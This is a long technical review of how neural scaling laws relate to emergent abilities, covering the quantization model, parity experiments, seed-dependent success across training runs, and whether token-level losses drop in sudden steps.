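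The losses *b* and *c* are assumed constant for simplicity. If the loss before learning is instead minus the logarithm of *p*ₖ, so that rarer quanta start with a higher loss, the result is a power law with a slowly changing logarithmic correction. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the separate laws for parameters and data do not determine a joint law. It builds one by assuming that capacity and data together limit the number of quanta, and it counts only unique tokens because rereading the same text adds no new rare skills.

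### The parity experiments

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew the quanta. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is 1, followed by 100 random task bits. The position of that 1 selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the right answer is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network is trained only on inputs and answers, so it has to learn which three bits matter for each subtask. Subtask *k* appears with probability proportional to *k*^−1.4, which makes α equal to 0.4.

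The experiments used small networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, trained on up to 5 million examples. Average loss followed a power law in parameters, data and training steps. On each subtask, though, loss stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order from the most frequent subtask to the least. Networks also learned each subtask only once model size and the amount of data passed rough thresholds.

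The exponents fit less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29 and the experiment gave 0.45. This is partly because rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than the theory assumes, with learning time proportional to frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. Using −0.81 in the derivation raises the prediction only to about 0.35. The finite number of subtasks probably explains some of the remaining gap, because a network that has learned most of the 500 subtasks has less loss left than it would if the power law continued forever.

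Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured how much averaging smooths the loss curve. They trained a network on 64 tasks, each the parity of two bits, with the *r*th most common task appearing in proportion to 1/*r*. The transition in the frequency-weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median task's. This ratio depends on the set-up, since a wider spread of task frequencies should raise it and equal frequencies should lower it. The network mostly learned more frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Four repeats with new starting weights or reshuffled frequencies gave weaker correlations, from −0.63 to −0.77.

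Minniti and colleagues' second test used 32 tasks that each combine two ingredients, one private to the task and one shared with seven other tasks. The answer is 0 if both ingredients are 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned neither ingredient can do no better than 0.81 bits of loss. One that has learned only the private ingredient can predict the answer with certainty when that ingredient is 0, but no better than chance when it is 1, so its loss averages half a bit at best. The loss on the task that the researchers highlight followed this pattern. The network learned the private ingredient by step 750, and the loss then stayed near half a bit for thousands of steps before the network learned the shared one. This was a single run, and the researchers caution that it does not show that the network computes the answer from those two ingredients internally.

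Even this staircase is an average over inputs, and single inputs can behave differently. For example, one input has a private ingredient of 1 and a shared ingredient of 0, so the answer is 1. A network that has learned neither ingredient should give that answer a probability of 75%, because three of the four combinations lead to it. Once the network learns the private ingredient, the probability should drop to 50%, and it should reach 100% only when the network also learns the shared ingredient. The best possible predictor therefore gets worse on this question before it gets better, although its average performance on the task only improves.

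### Why skills come suddenly, and in what order

Michaud and colleagues assume that a model learns each skill suddenly and learns the most useful skills first. They give a rough argument for the timing, based on gradient sizes, but do not derive the suddenness from how networks train. Later theorists have tried to derive it, but they disagree about the causes.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, trace the suddenness to the layers of a network. In their simplified model, the strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, one per layer. Growth in either number speeds up growth in the other, so progress accelerates until the skill is nearly complete. If a skill starts at a small fraction *r*₀ of its full strength, its fraction after *T* training steps is

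$$r(T)=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1}{r_0}-1\right)e^{-Bp_kT}},$$

where *B* is a constant that includes the learning rate. Frequent skills come first because *p*ₖ sets the speed.

The formula gives an S-shaped curve, not an instant jump. Rarer skills take more training steps both to appear and to finish, but the ratio of the training time needed to reach 90% of a skill to the time needed to reach 10% is the same for every skill with the same *r*₀. This ratio is about 1.9 if *r*₀ is one in a thousand, and about 1.4 if *r*₀ is one in a million. The model's "discrete" quanta are therefore learned over a definite stretch of training, which is proportionally shorter when the network starts with less of the skill.

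Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a real two-layer network learning a single parity task, then predicted when a similar network would learn each of five such tasks. The skills appeared at about the predicted times but took longer than predicted to learn fully, because the network spread each parity over several neurons that developed at different rates. The theory explains less about the effects of data and model size, because there it assumes the sudden jump in each skill. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified layered networks, describes the basic version of the model as learning a skill if and only if the training set includes an example of it and the model already has the matching function.

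In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that competition between skills is the main cause. They trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. If learning speed were proportional to frequency, the rarer task would have taken ten times as long to learn. It took about twice as long, and the network began to improve rapidly on it only after learning the more frequent task. They call this the domino effect.

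They attribute it to the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. The widely used Adam optimizer rescales the change to each weight, which partly cancels the advantage of a large error signal. In the extreme case, where only the sign of the signal counts, the most frequent unfinished skill determines the sign for nearly every weight. Once the network has learned that skill, the next most frequent one determines the signs. The time to learn the *n*th skill is then proportional to *n* rather than to 1/*p*ₙ, and the exponent for training steps rises from α/(α+1) to α. When Liu and colleagues repeated the 500-subtask experiment with several versions of Adam, the exponents from the best-performing versions tended to lie between the two values.

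In the simplified model, skills are learned one after another only when their frequencies are very unequal, and then mainly for the first few skills. The other skills have smoother learning curves. This is a problem for the claim that every quantum is learned suddenly, because a power law produces many rare skills with similar frequencies.

A network may also have to learn a skill's prerequisites before the skill itself. In another of their experiments, a network learned the parity of four bits right after it had learned the parities of the two pairs that make up the four. It took much longer to learn the parity of four unrelated bits. Minniti and colleagues build prerequisites into the theory by making a skill's learning time proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by how often examples need it. For instance, a network that has to compute *x*⁸ on every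 example may still learn to square numbers first, because squaring three times gives *x*⁸.

On this view, the order of learning depends on the training data even when the skills stay the same. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on simple tasks and on composite tasks built from them, and changed only how often each kind appeared. When the composite tasks were 1.1 times as frequent, none of the 96, counted over three runs, was learned before the simpler task it built on. When they were five times as frequent, 73 were, which suggests the networks learned them directly instead of building on the simple ones.

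The hierarchy can also produce the power law of frequencies. If each level has twice as many skills as the one above it, and a typical skill is needed 2.3 times less often, α is 0.2. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) derives a smooth power law from sharp transitions in a different hierarchical model, though it fixes the hierarchy in advance and uses random Gaussian inputs.

### One quantum or many behind a single answer

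The derivation of the scaling law assumes that every prediction depends on exactly one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, by analogy with diseases like cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene, and call predictions that depend on several quanta polygenic. This distinction matters more than anything else in the model for whether performance on a single question should jump.

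Performance on a single question can improve smoothly if many quanta each contribute a little, just as a benchmark score can improve smoothly because it averages many questions. Suppose a one-token answer starts with a loss of 3, which is a success probability of 5%. If the answer is monogenic and its quantum removes all of the loss, the probability jumps from 5% to 100% at one point on the scaling axis. Suppose instead that 30 quanta each reduce the loss by 0.1, and that a model family learns them at even intervals on a logarithmic axis over a thousandfold increase in compute. Then no single quantum raises the probability by more than 10 points, and going from 10% to 90% takes more than a hundredfold increase in compute.

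A polygenic item can still jump. The example assumes that the quanta's contributions add up, but some questions require all of their quanta. If a long sum needs ten quanta and the model has nine, the success probability may stay near zero until the model learns the tenth, and then rise sharply. An item can also jump because its quanta lie close together in the learning order, as Michaud and colleagues point out for whole tasks.

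The two views therefore make different predictions about the same question. In the mirage argument's worked example, raising exact-match accuracy on a ten-token answer from 10% to 90% required a 480-fold increase in model size. If a correct answer instead requires ten quanta, most of that rise should happen at once.

### How far the evidence goes

A power law in the average loss is compatible with discrete skills, but it is not evidence for them. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) points out that step-like learning of single features can add up to any decreasing curve. The theory assumes a power law in the frequencies, and this assumption produces the power law in the total.

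Gradually learned skills can also produce the same power law. Suppose that the loss on each skill decays exponentially during training, with no plateau, at a rate proportional to the skill's frequency. The average loss still falls as the number of training steps to the power −α/(α+1), as it does when each skill is learned in a single jump. This is because every skill follows the same curve, stretched in time according to its frequency. The shape of that curve affects the constant in front of the power law but not the exponent, so even a perfect match between predicted and measured exponents would not show whether skills are learned suddenly or gradually.

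Power laws also have explanations that don't involve skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* describes a model of data that covers both discrete subtasks and the case where a network approximates a smooth function more and more finely. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Yizhou Liu attributes part of the loss to interference between the many features a network packs into a limited width, and another part to errors that its layers reduce by averaging. Minniti and colleagues, who favour quanta, accept that a scaling curve alone cannot establish their mechanism.

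The parity experiments show sharp learning directly, but the choice of task favours it. Knowing two of the three relevant bits is no more useful for predicting the parity than knowing none. For much of what a language model learns, partial knowledge does help, since a model that only half understands a topic can still rule out many next words. The control bits also make every input monogenic by design, meaning that each input depends on a single skill. The experiments establish that sudden gains *can* average into a smooth curve in a real network, but they leave open how much of language consists of such gains.

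A different problem with polygenicity is that, without restrictions, it can fit any loss curve. A token whose loss drops sharply is called monogenic, one whose loss drifts down is called polygenic, and one whose loss falls in stages is said to have a few quanta. Michaud and colleagues found that most tokens in real text improve at several scales. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that treating learning as smooth may be simpler than supposing that most predictions depend on many hidden steps.

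The solution is to identify the quanta independently and then predict which items will jump. Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta by grouping tokens whose errors would change a network's weights in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. But the method assumes that each token depends on one quantum, and on the parity data it gave an exponent of about 1.1 for the fall in frequencies, when the true value is 1.4. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can find quanta only after training, that these often do not match skills a person would recognise, and that the theory usually ignores how skills build on each other.

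Minniti and colleagues got further on a small problem. They trained a three-layer language model to turn digits into words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six", and looked for on-or-off units in the record of its training. They found 13, and a simplified model built from them chose the same next word as the original 85% of the time. The units accounted for 45% to 53% of the variation in how much each training update helped each prediction, depending on the layer. The same number of components that could vary in strength and take negative values accounted for 75% to 79%. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since a less restricted description always fits at least as well. Still, the on-or-off description missed about half the variation, even on a task with simple, known rules.

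A sharp drop on one token is also inconclusive, because it could be noise. Michaud and colleagues had only one training run per model size for their language models, and they note that several runs with different random seeds would help to show whether the average across runs also drops sharply. The average might not, since the curves in their parity experiments were noisier for model size than for data, possibly because the starting weights influence which skills a network learns.

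## The view that each training run jumps while the odds change gradually

Two models of the same size, trained on the same text, may end up with different abilities if their starting weights influence which skills they learn. Zhao and colleagues base a third explanation of emergence on this possibility. They trained many copies of the same network and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data. Some copies learned the skill and others didn't, with few in between. The share of copies that learned it rose gradually with network size. If this explanation is right, a jump between two model sizes is real for the particular models on the plot, but the size at which it happens depends partly on chance.

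This view conflicts with both of the others. Under the mirage argument, progress should be steady when measured continuously, but Zhao and colleagues found separate clusters of runs even in the loss. Under the quantization model, learning can be sudden, but every well-trained network is assumed to learn the quanta in the same order, so two runs of the same size should have the same skills.

### Two clusters of runs

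Let π(*N*) be the share of runs at model size *N* that learn the skill. If successful runs score *S* on average and failed runs score *F*, the mean score over all runs is

$$M(N)=\pi(N)\,S+\bigl(1-\pi(N)\bigr)F=F+\pi(N)\,(S-F).$$

If *S* and *F* stay fixed, the mean rises exactly as gradually as the share of successful runs. The mode, which is the most common score, does not. If both clusters are equally tight, the mode stays near *F* until half the runs succeed and then moves straight to *S*. For example, suppose successful runs score 95%, failed runs score 5%, and the share of successes rises over four model sizes:

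| Model size | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeed | 10% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Mean score | 14% | 41% | 59% | 86% |
| Most common score | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |

No single run scores near 41% or 59%. A researcher who trains one model per size draws one run from each column, and has a 68% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5% to 95%. The jump comes at the third size in 29% of cases, and at the second and the largest in 19% each. The researcher has a 28% chance of seeing at least one reversal, in which a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded. The most likely sequence with a reversal is failure, success, failure, success, at 13%. In the remaining 4% of cases, all four models succeed or all four fail.

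The share of successful runs differs from a single model's success probability on an item. At the second size in the example, 40% of the models are almost always right and the rest are almost always wrong. Sampling more answers from one model gives no information about how the other runs would have turned out.

### Counting, adding and asking questions

Zhao and colleagues looked for these clusters in small networks tested on longer inputs than they had seen in training. In the counting task, a network that received 5 and 9 had to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The researchers trained 250 seeds at each network size and tested them on sequences of length 60, beyond the training range, which included length 30. For addition, they trained 200 seeds at each size on numbers with their digits reversed and again tested them on longer inputs. At many of the sizes, the seeds' exact-match accuracies fell into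 two clusters.

They then ranked the seeds by breakthroughness and by linearity. As the networks grew, performance jumped sharply for the top five seeds on the first measure and improved fairly steadily for the top five on the second. These were the most extreme of 200 or more seeds, so they don't show what is typical. A seed's curve also doesn't follow one network as it grows, because the same seed number produces different initial weights in networks of different sizes. But the curves show what different researchers might see if each trained one model per size.

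Exact-match scoring alone could have created the two clusters, so the researchers also measured the probability of the least likely token in each correct answer. The clusters remained, but they were clearer in addition than in counting, where the failed runs had a wide range of losses.

The counting task also produced a U-shaped curve. When the researchers kept the networks at four layers and made them wider, mean accuracy fell and then recovered because the share of runs that succeeded fell and then rose. The successful runs got steadily better as width increased. Some reversals in published scaling curves could have the same cause, but this can't be checked with only one run per size.

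The third task was turning statements into questions, with 80 seeds per set-up. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a network has to move "does" to the front. All the training examples fit a cruder rule equally well: move the first auxiliary verb, which here is "doesn't". Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70% on test sentences that distinguish the two rules. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but they did not all apply the same one.

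The odds did not always change gradually. The training data also contained sentences that the network only had to copy, and some of these favoured the correct rule. When those made up 10% of the copied sentences, the mean score over all seeds jumped from near zero to about 80%. Individual seeds still split between the two rules, but the share that chose the right one also rose abruptly, at least over the mixes the researchers tried. The claim of smooth odds is therefore better supported for network size than for training data.

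### A minimum capacity below the visible jump

The second cluster, made up of successful runs, does not appear at every model size. One-layer networks learned to count almost perfectly within the training range, but none could count well beyond it, however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues infer that a task requires a minimum model capacity, below which no seed succeeds. Just above that minimum, a few runs succeed, and the distribution can change abruptly from one cluster to two. Most runs still fail there, and success becomes more common than failure only at considerably larger sizes.

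In the table's example, the minimum capacity might be just below that of the smallest model. Crossing it would raise the share of successes from 0% to 10% and the mean score from 5% to 14%, changes that are easy to miss. The most common score would jump two sizes later. So there may be a real threshold of scale, but at a smaller size than a plot with one model per size would usually show.

The measured threshold depends on the number of runs. If one run in a thousand succeeded at a given size, 250 runs would have a 78% chance of including no successes, and that size would seem to be below the minimum capacity. A test with too few questions can miss a low success rate in the same way. The second cluster could therefore seem to appear suddenly when its small but growing share of runs became large enough to detect. The one-layer result is more convincing because the models failed at every width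 tested and there are plausible reasons why a single layer would be too shallow for the task.

### Clusters in pre-trained language models

Training dozens of language models from scratch is expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last layer to random values using up to 80 different seeds. They then trained the resulting copies further on data mixes in which MMLU questions made up 5%, 10%, or at least 20% of the total. The scaling axis in this experiment is the share of MMLU data, not model size.

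With 10% MMLU data, the smaller model's copies fell into separate clusters by their loss on the MMLU test. The researchers applied a dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the nearest distribution with a single peak. If the runs had formed one cluster, a departure this large would have occurred less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001). The copies' training loss, however, formed one smooth and nearly symmetric peak. With 5% MMLU data, clusters appeared in the loss but not in the accuracy scores, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the mirage argument.

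This is good evidence of bimodality, but weaker evidence about how language models acquire knowledge. All the copies kept the same lower layers, which had already learned a great deal during Qwen's original training. Much of what the copies had to relearn was probably how to turn that knowledge into the letter A, B, C or D. The results for the larger model also come from only 20 seeds per mix, which is a small sample for identifying clusters.

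Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) present evidence in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* that the answer format matters. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. After 210 billion tokens, the models averaged 25.9% on standard MMLU, barely better than guessing. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of the letters, the same models averaged 37.5%. Evidently, the models could identify some answers by their text but not yet by their letter. On the lettered version, a single 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy and its probability of the correct answer both jumped after about 800 billion tokens. The ten smaller runs ended long before that point, so their close agreement on MMLU does not show whether they would have jumped at the same time.

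The ten models also had similar scores on tests where they scored well above chance. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, they averaged 70.1%, with a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.2 points. If runs of this size split into clear successes and failures on individual skills, the split does not show in a broad benchmark score.

### Runs that began from scratch

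A broad benchmark could hide such splits, because different runs may succeed on different questions. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and each run has an independent 50% chance of learning each one. Any two runs would disagree on about half the questions, yet their total scores would typically differ by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found a milder version of this pattern. They extended Pythia, a family of openly available models, to ten seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two runs whose training had been unstable. But agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This may not mean that the runs had different skills, because small models guess a lot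 and two models that are both guessing will often choose different answers.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested single questions on the same fifty runs. One question repeated a string of numbers but left out the last, which the model had to supply. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million could do this by the end of training, but some smaller models could not. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between models of the same size trained from different seeds. In one 410-million-parameter run, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 between two consecutive checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart in a 143,000-step run.

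These results address the main weakness of the Qwen experiment, because the models started from random weights. They also show jumps within a run, which final scores from models of different sizes cannot show. But ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the odds. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. All the models were also far smaller than current ones, and the skills were elementary. It is unknown whether reasoning or programming skills vary between runs in the same way.

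Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models have better odds because each attention head, a component that selects which earlier tokens to use, may search separately for the pattern that a skill needs. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an article about the same experiments, compares the heads to lottery tickets. If each head had a 1% chance of finding the pattern, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 8% in a network with 8 heads, 47% with 64 heads, and 92% with 256 heads. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many heads, whatever the chance per head. The odds can therefore rise slowly even if every successful run learns the skill suddenly. The calculation is too simple for the real models, where the skills depended on several heads at once.

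### Why runs can still agree on most tokens

Other evidence suggests that chance has little effect on what a model learns and when. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed a million tokens through five training runs and found a correlation of 0.84 between runs in when the model learned each token. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, also saw predictions of the same tokens improve at similar times in three runs.

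Even with a high correlation between runs, chance can considerably change when a token is learned. The correlation means only that tokens learned early in one run tend to be learned early in another. Suppose the learning times of different tokens have a standard deviation of a factor of 3. With a correlation of 0.84, the times for the same token in two runs would still typically differ by a factor of almost 2, though some of that would be measurement error. This makes no difference to the final model if most runs learn the token in the first tenth of training, but it determines whether the model has a skill that a typical run learns just as training ends.

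For instance, suppose a skill's learning time varies between runs along a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, with a standard deviation of a factor of 2. If the typical learning time is twice the length of training, 16% of runs finish with the skill. If it equals the length of training, 50% do, and if it is half as long, 84% do. Larger models learn sooner, so the share of successful runs rises smoothly with size. Runs also seem to agree least where agreement matters most, since both Chang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found more variation among examples that models learned late.

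Timing cannot explain all the failures, however. The counting and addition networks had finished learning their training data, and in the question task the training data fit two different rules. Token losses measure performance on text like the training text, where training pushes all runs toward the same predictions. On inputs unlike any in training, two networks with the same training loss can follow different rules. More training might help a run that is only late, but a run that has settled on the wrong rule may never switch.

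## Whether the loss on individual tokens drops abruptly

Token losses provide the first direct test of the three views, because they have no pass mark that could create a jump. If the mirage argument is right, each token's loss should decline about as gradually as the average does. With the exponent of 0.5 from the earlier examples, scale must increase 81-fold for a token's loss to fall from 90% to 10% of its starting value. Under the quantization model, the loss on a token that depends on one quantum should stay flat, drop over a narrow range, and then level off. If the timing is random, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, the drop should come at different points in different runs.

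### Seven Pythia models and ten million tokens

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues tried this test on seven Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the weights that convert tokens to vectors and back. They measured each model's loss on about 10 million tokens from a test set. Average loss followed a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083, except for the largest model.

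The loss dropped at a single model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. The model sizes are a factor of 2.6 apart on average, so a real drop between two neighbouring models would span a far smaller range of sizes than an 81-fold decline. But the researchers had only one run per size, which leaves room for noise, and they picked extreme examples from a very large number of curves. If chance produced a clean step on one token in 100,000, there would be about 100 such steps among 10 million tokens.

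Unlike in the parity experiments, where a network had either solved a subtask or not, the losses in Pythia did not form two clusters. Losses near zero were the most common, and became more so as models grew, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, to which the model gave a probability between 3% and 0.1%. This doesn't refute the idea of quanta, since the losses on different tokens can start and finish at many different levels, but it makes the results for ordinary text harder to interpret than the parity results.

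### Sudden changes that recur between runs

Repeating a training run can help rule out noise as the cause of abrupt changes in loss. Chang and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, varying the initial weights and the order of the training text, and saved 222 checkpoints from each run to track loss over training steps. The loss on many tokens rose and fell suddenly, and these changes recurred across runs. A token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

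Random fluctuation within a run can't explain this agreement, and particular training examples can't either, because each run was trained on the text in a different order. Chang and colleagues infer that a model has to reach some state before it can learn certain predictions, which fits the idea that skills have prerequisites. After the first 1,000 steps, the losses of any two runs at the same checkpoint also had a correlation above 0.95.

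These results cover only training steps. The runs that van der Wal and colleagues released should let researchers check whether the drops between Pythia model sizes also recur across seeds, at least for small models.

In Chang and colleagues' runs, the loss on many tokens did not fall steadily. Of 269 tokens that the models predicted very well by the end but had "forgotten" badly earlier in training, 92% showed a sudden rise in loss of more than 2.5 bits that later reversed. This is probably partly because the models passed through cruder ways of predicting. Around step 1,000, their predictions most closely matched the overall frequencies of tokens, then the statistics of two-token sequences, then three, four and five. A common word in an unlikely place would become easier to predict in the first stage and harder afterwards. The loss on a word can rise without the model getting worse, because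 the model may have correctly learned that other words are more likely there.

Xia and colleagues had earlier found similar patterns in the OPT models. At a given average loss, mostly the same tokens were improving fastest at every model size, while others stagnated or got worse before improving. The stagnating tokens were mostly connecting words, determiners, punctuation and the later parts of words. The researchers could not find what the tokens that first got worse had in common, although such tokens appeared at every model size. Anyone who claims that tokens are learned in steps also has to explain the tokens that stagnate or first get worse.

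### Fitting one step to every token

Wang and colleagues made the most ambitious version of that claim in June 2026. They argue that token losses typically fall in one localized step, and that the smooth scaling law comes from the spread of the steps' timing. They used more than 110 training runs, divided between three scaling axes:

| Scaling axis | Models | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | One main run with 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens |
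| Training data | 50 runs with 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 models, about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens each |

The paper's summary gives its scale as "up to 6B parameters and 300B training tokens", but no single model reached both figures. The largest models were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

For each token, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. If *a* is the position on the scaling axis, the fitted loss is

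$$\ell(a)=\ell_{\text{post}}+\Delta\left[1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(a-\tau)}}\right].$$

The learning time τ is the midpoint of the drop, Δ is its size, λ is its steepness, and ℓ_post is the plateau that follows. The drop goes from 10% to 90% complete over a distance of about 4.4/λ. The researchers call the slope of the fitted curve, a hump centred on τ, the token's learning pulse.

They then separated the shape of the pulses from their timing. They shifted every pulse so that its centre was at zero and averaged them to get a template, *g*. They also counted how many tokens had each learning time, which gave a distribution *p*(τ), the learning-time spectrum. If all tokens share roughly the same pulse, the rate at which the average loss falls should be

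$$-\frac{dL}{da}\approx\int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The average loss falls quickly where many tokens are in the middle of their drops. If it follows a power law with exponent α, its rate of fall is proportional to *a*^−(α+1), so the number of tokens with a given learning time must decrease in the same way. The measured spectrum roughly followed this pattern, with many tokens learned early and a long tail learned late. The reconstructed rate closely matched the measured one on all three axes. In a check with a 19-million-parameter model, four combinations of training data and tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) gave an R² between 0.955 and 0.988, where 1 is a perfect match.

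The model learned tokens in books, papers and general web text first, then those in mathematics, and finally those in code. It learned frequent tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before those that needed hundreds.

The researchers also trained a small network on arithmetic with remainders, using expressions of ten different lengths and changing only how often each length appeared. With equal frequencies, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. The loss on single answers fell in very clear steps, staying near the level of guessing and then dropping close to zero. The network learned the examples in a similar order under the two training mixes, with a correlation of 0.87 across those it learned in both. This experiment gives good evidence that the mix of easy and hard material shapes the average curve. But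 each example has one right answer, a single token, and a network that can do most of the arithmetic may still get that answer completely wrong, so the task favours sharp steps much as parity does.

### How much a good fit proves

A sigmoid can describe a gradual decline almost as well as a sudden one. If the middle 80% of its drop spans the whole training run, it deviates from a straight line by at most about 6% of the drop seen in training, and a wider sigmoid is even closer to straight. A sigmoid centred before the first checkpoint can follow a loss that falls quickly and then levels off. A good fit is therefore not enough to show that the token was learned suddenly. The fitted sigmoid must also be steep, and it must describe the curve better than a gradual alternative would.

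Wang and colleagues do not report such a comparison for single tokens in real text. They use representative curves from three runs to argue that token losses do not follow power laws. They also show 50 curves from the main run, five from each tenth of the training period, but these are "high-signal examples", chosen because the change stands out from the noise. The 50 curves show that steps occur throughout training, but not how common they are.

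*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reports nearly the opposite. It measures the loss on each token when OLMo-2, an openly available language model, is trained on several amounts of data. The loss curves were often noisy and had no obvious shared form. Power laws fitted a substantial fraction of them well. As in Wang and colleagues' work, the clean scaling law appeared only after averaging over many tokens.

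Both papers could be describing the same kind of data, because a step and a power law may both fit closely when a curve is noisy enough. A fair test would fit both shapes to half of each token's checkpoints and compare how well they predict the other half. Wang and colleagues have released a million token curves, so other researchers could run this test without training any models. Until someone does, I think the evidence is too weak to claim that most tokens are learned in steps, though it seems strong enough to claim that some are.

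The match with the average curve doesn't settle the question either, because a sigmoid can imitate a slow decline, so a collection of fitted sigmoids can reproduce the average whether or not the real curves have steps. The power law also doesn't require a spread of learning times. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives a power law in training time, with an exponent of 1/3, from how networks turn scores into probabilities and how the loss penalises errors when one next token is much likelier than the rest. It reports the same exponent in Pythia models. Michaud and colleagues had measured only 0.037 to 0.06 over training steps in the same family, but a fitted exponent depends heavily on how much unavoidable loss one subtracts first.

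Some of the similarity between pulses also comes from the method. A pulse defined as the slope of a sigmoid is a symmetric hump, whatever the token's real curve looks like, so averages of many pulses will resemble each other. The pulses for seven kinds of text, from web pages to code, had similarities of at least 0.999 out of 1 with the overall template. The steepness figures are more informative because the method does not fix them in advance. The median steepness for each kind of text was within 16% of the overall median.

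Tokens whose loss rises or never improves are hard to describe with a single step. Wang and colleagues let the fitted drop be negative, so the fit can represent a rising loss, and they distinguish tokens learned early, tokens learned late and tokens not learned at all. But a sigmoid has only one transition, so if a token's loss falls, rises and falls again, the fit captures at most the dominant change. For this reason, Chang and colleagues fitted single tokens with a flexible curve of 25 short segments instead of a sigmoid. Even then, the date at which a token was "learned" could mislead. They examined 122 tokens that seemed to be learned very early and were very unlikely given the four tokens before them. For 96% of these, the loss never improved by more than 5% over random guessing.

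The size of the drop matters as much as its steepness. The median drop in Wang and colleagues' main analysis was 0.815. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, a drop of that size raises the probability of the correct token by a factor of about 2.3, for example from 20% to 45%. Even if the drop were instantaneous, the model would not have gone from almost never predicting the token to almost always predicting it.

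### Equal widths in steps are not equal widths in scale

Wang and colleagues fitted their sigmoids on a linear axis and found that early and late drops took a similar number of training steps. The late drops are therefore much sharper on a logarithmic axis. For example, if every drop takes 10,000 steps to go from 10% to 90%, a drop centred on step 10,000 runs from step 5,000 to step 15,000, a threefold increase in training. A drop centred on step 200,000 runs from step 195,000 to step 205,000, an increase of only about 5%.

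The same reasoning applies to model size, which Wang and colleagues measure in operations per token, from 0.42 to 5 billion. If a drop is 1 billion operations wide and centred on 1 billion, the model has to triple in size to complete it. If it is centred on 4.5 billion, a 25% increase is enough. Skills that only the largest models have would then appear over a smaller proportional increase in size than skills that small models already have.

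If the equal widths are real, they are evidence against some theories of both gradual and sudden learning. The formula of Nam and colleagues implies that a skill that takes ten times as long to appear also takes ten times as long to complete. The gradual alternative, in which each skill's loss decays at a rate proportional to the skill's frequency, implies the same stretching. Both therefore predict that later drops should take more training steps. However, the fitting could also produce equal widths. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced and a token's loss is mostly noise, the best-fitting sigmoid may match a fluctuation a few checkpoints wide, wherever in training it falls.

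The evidence on model size is the weakest of the three, because differences between runs may account for part of any apparent step. The largest model is also only 12 times the size of the smallest. If a token's loss declined over an 81-fold increase in size, that range would show only part of the decline, and the positions of the plateaus in the fit would be guesses.

### Using learning times to speed up training

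Wang and colleagues also used learning times to choose training data. They estimated when a 290-million-parameter model learned each of a billion tokens, and ranked text samples by the share of their tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. From step 2,000 on, they trained more on the highest-ranked samples and less on the lowest. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

The speed-up shows that the learning times contain useful information, but it is not evidence that learning is abrupt. A token whose loss declined gradually between those steps would indicate just as well that the text suited that stage of training. In a second experiment, the researchers used no sigmoids. They fitted a power law to the loss of each whole sample and favoured the samples whose curves predicted the most improvement. Training still became about 12% faster.

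The curve evidently changes because a sample contains many tokens learned at different times, and averaging over them makes the loss smooth enough for a power law to describe it usefully. So even if every token is learned abruptly, the loss on a whole paragraph may still be smooth.

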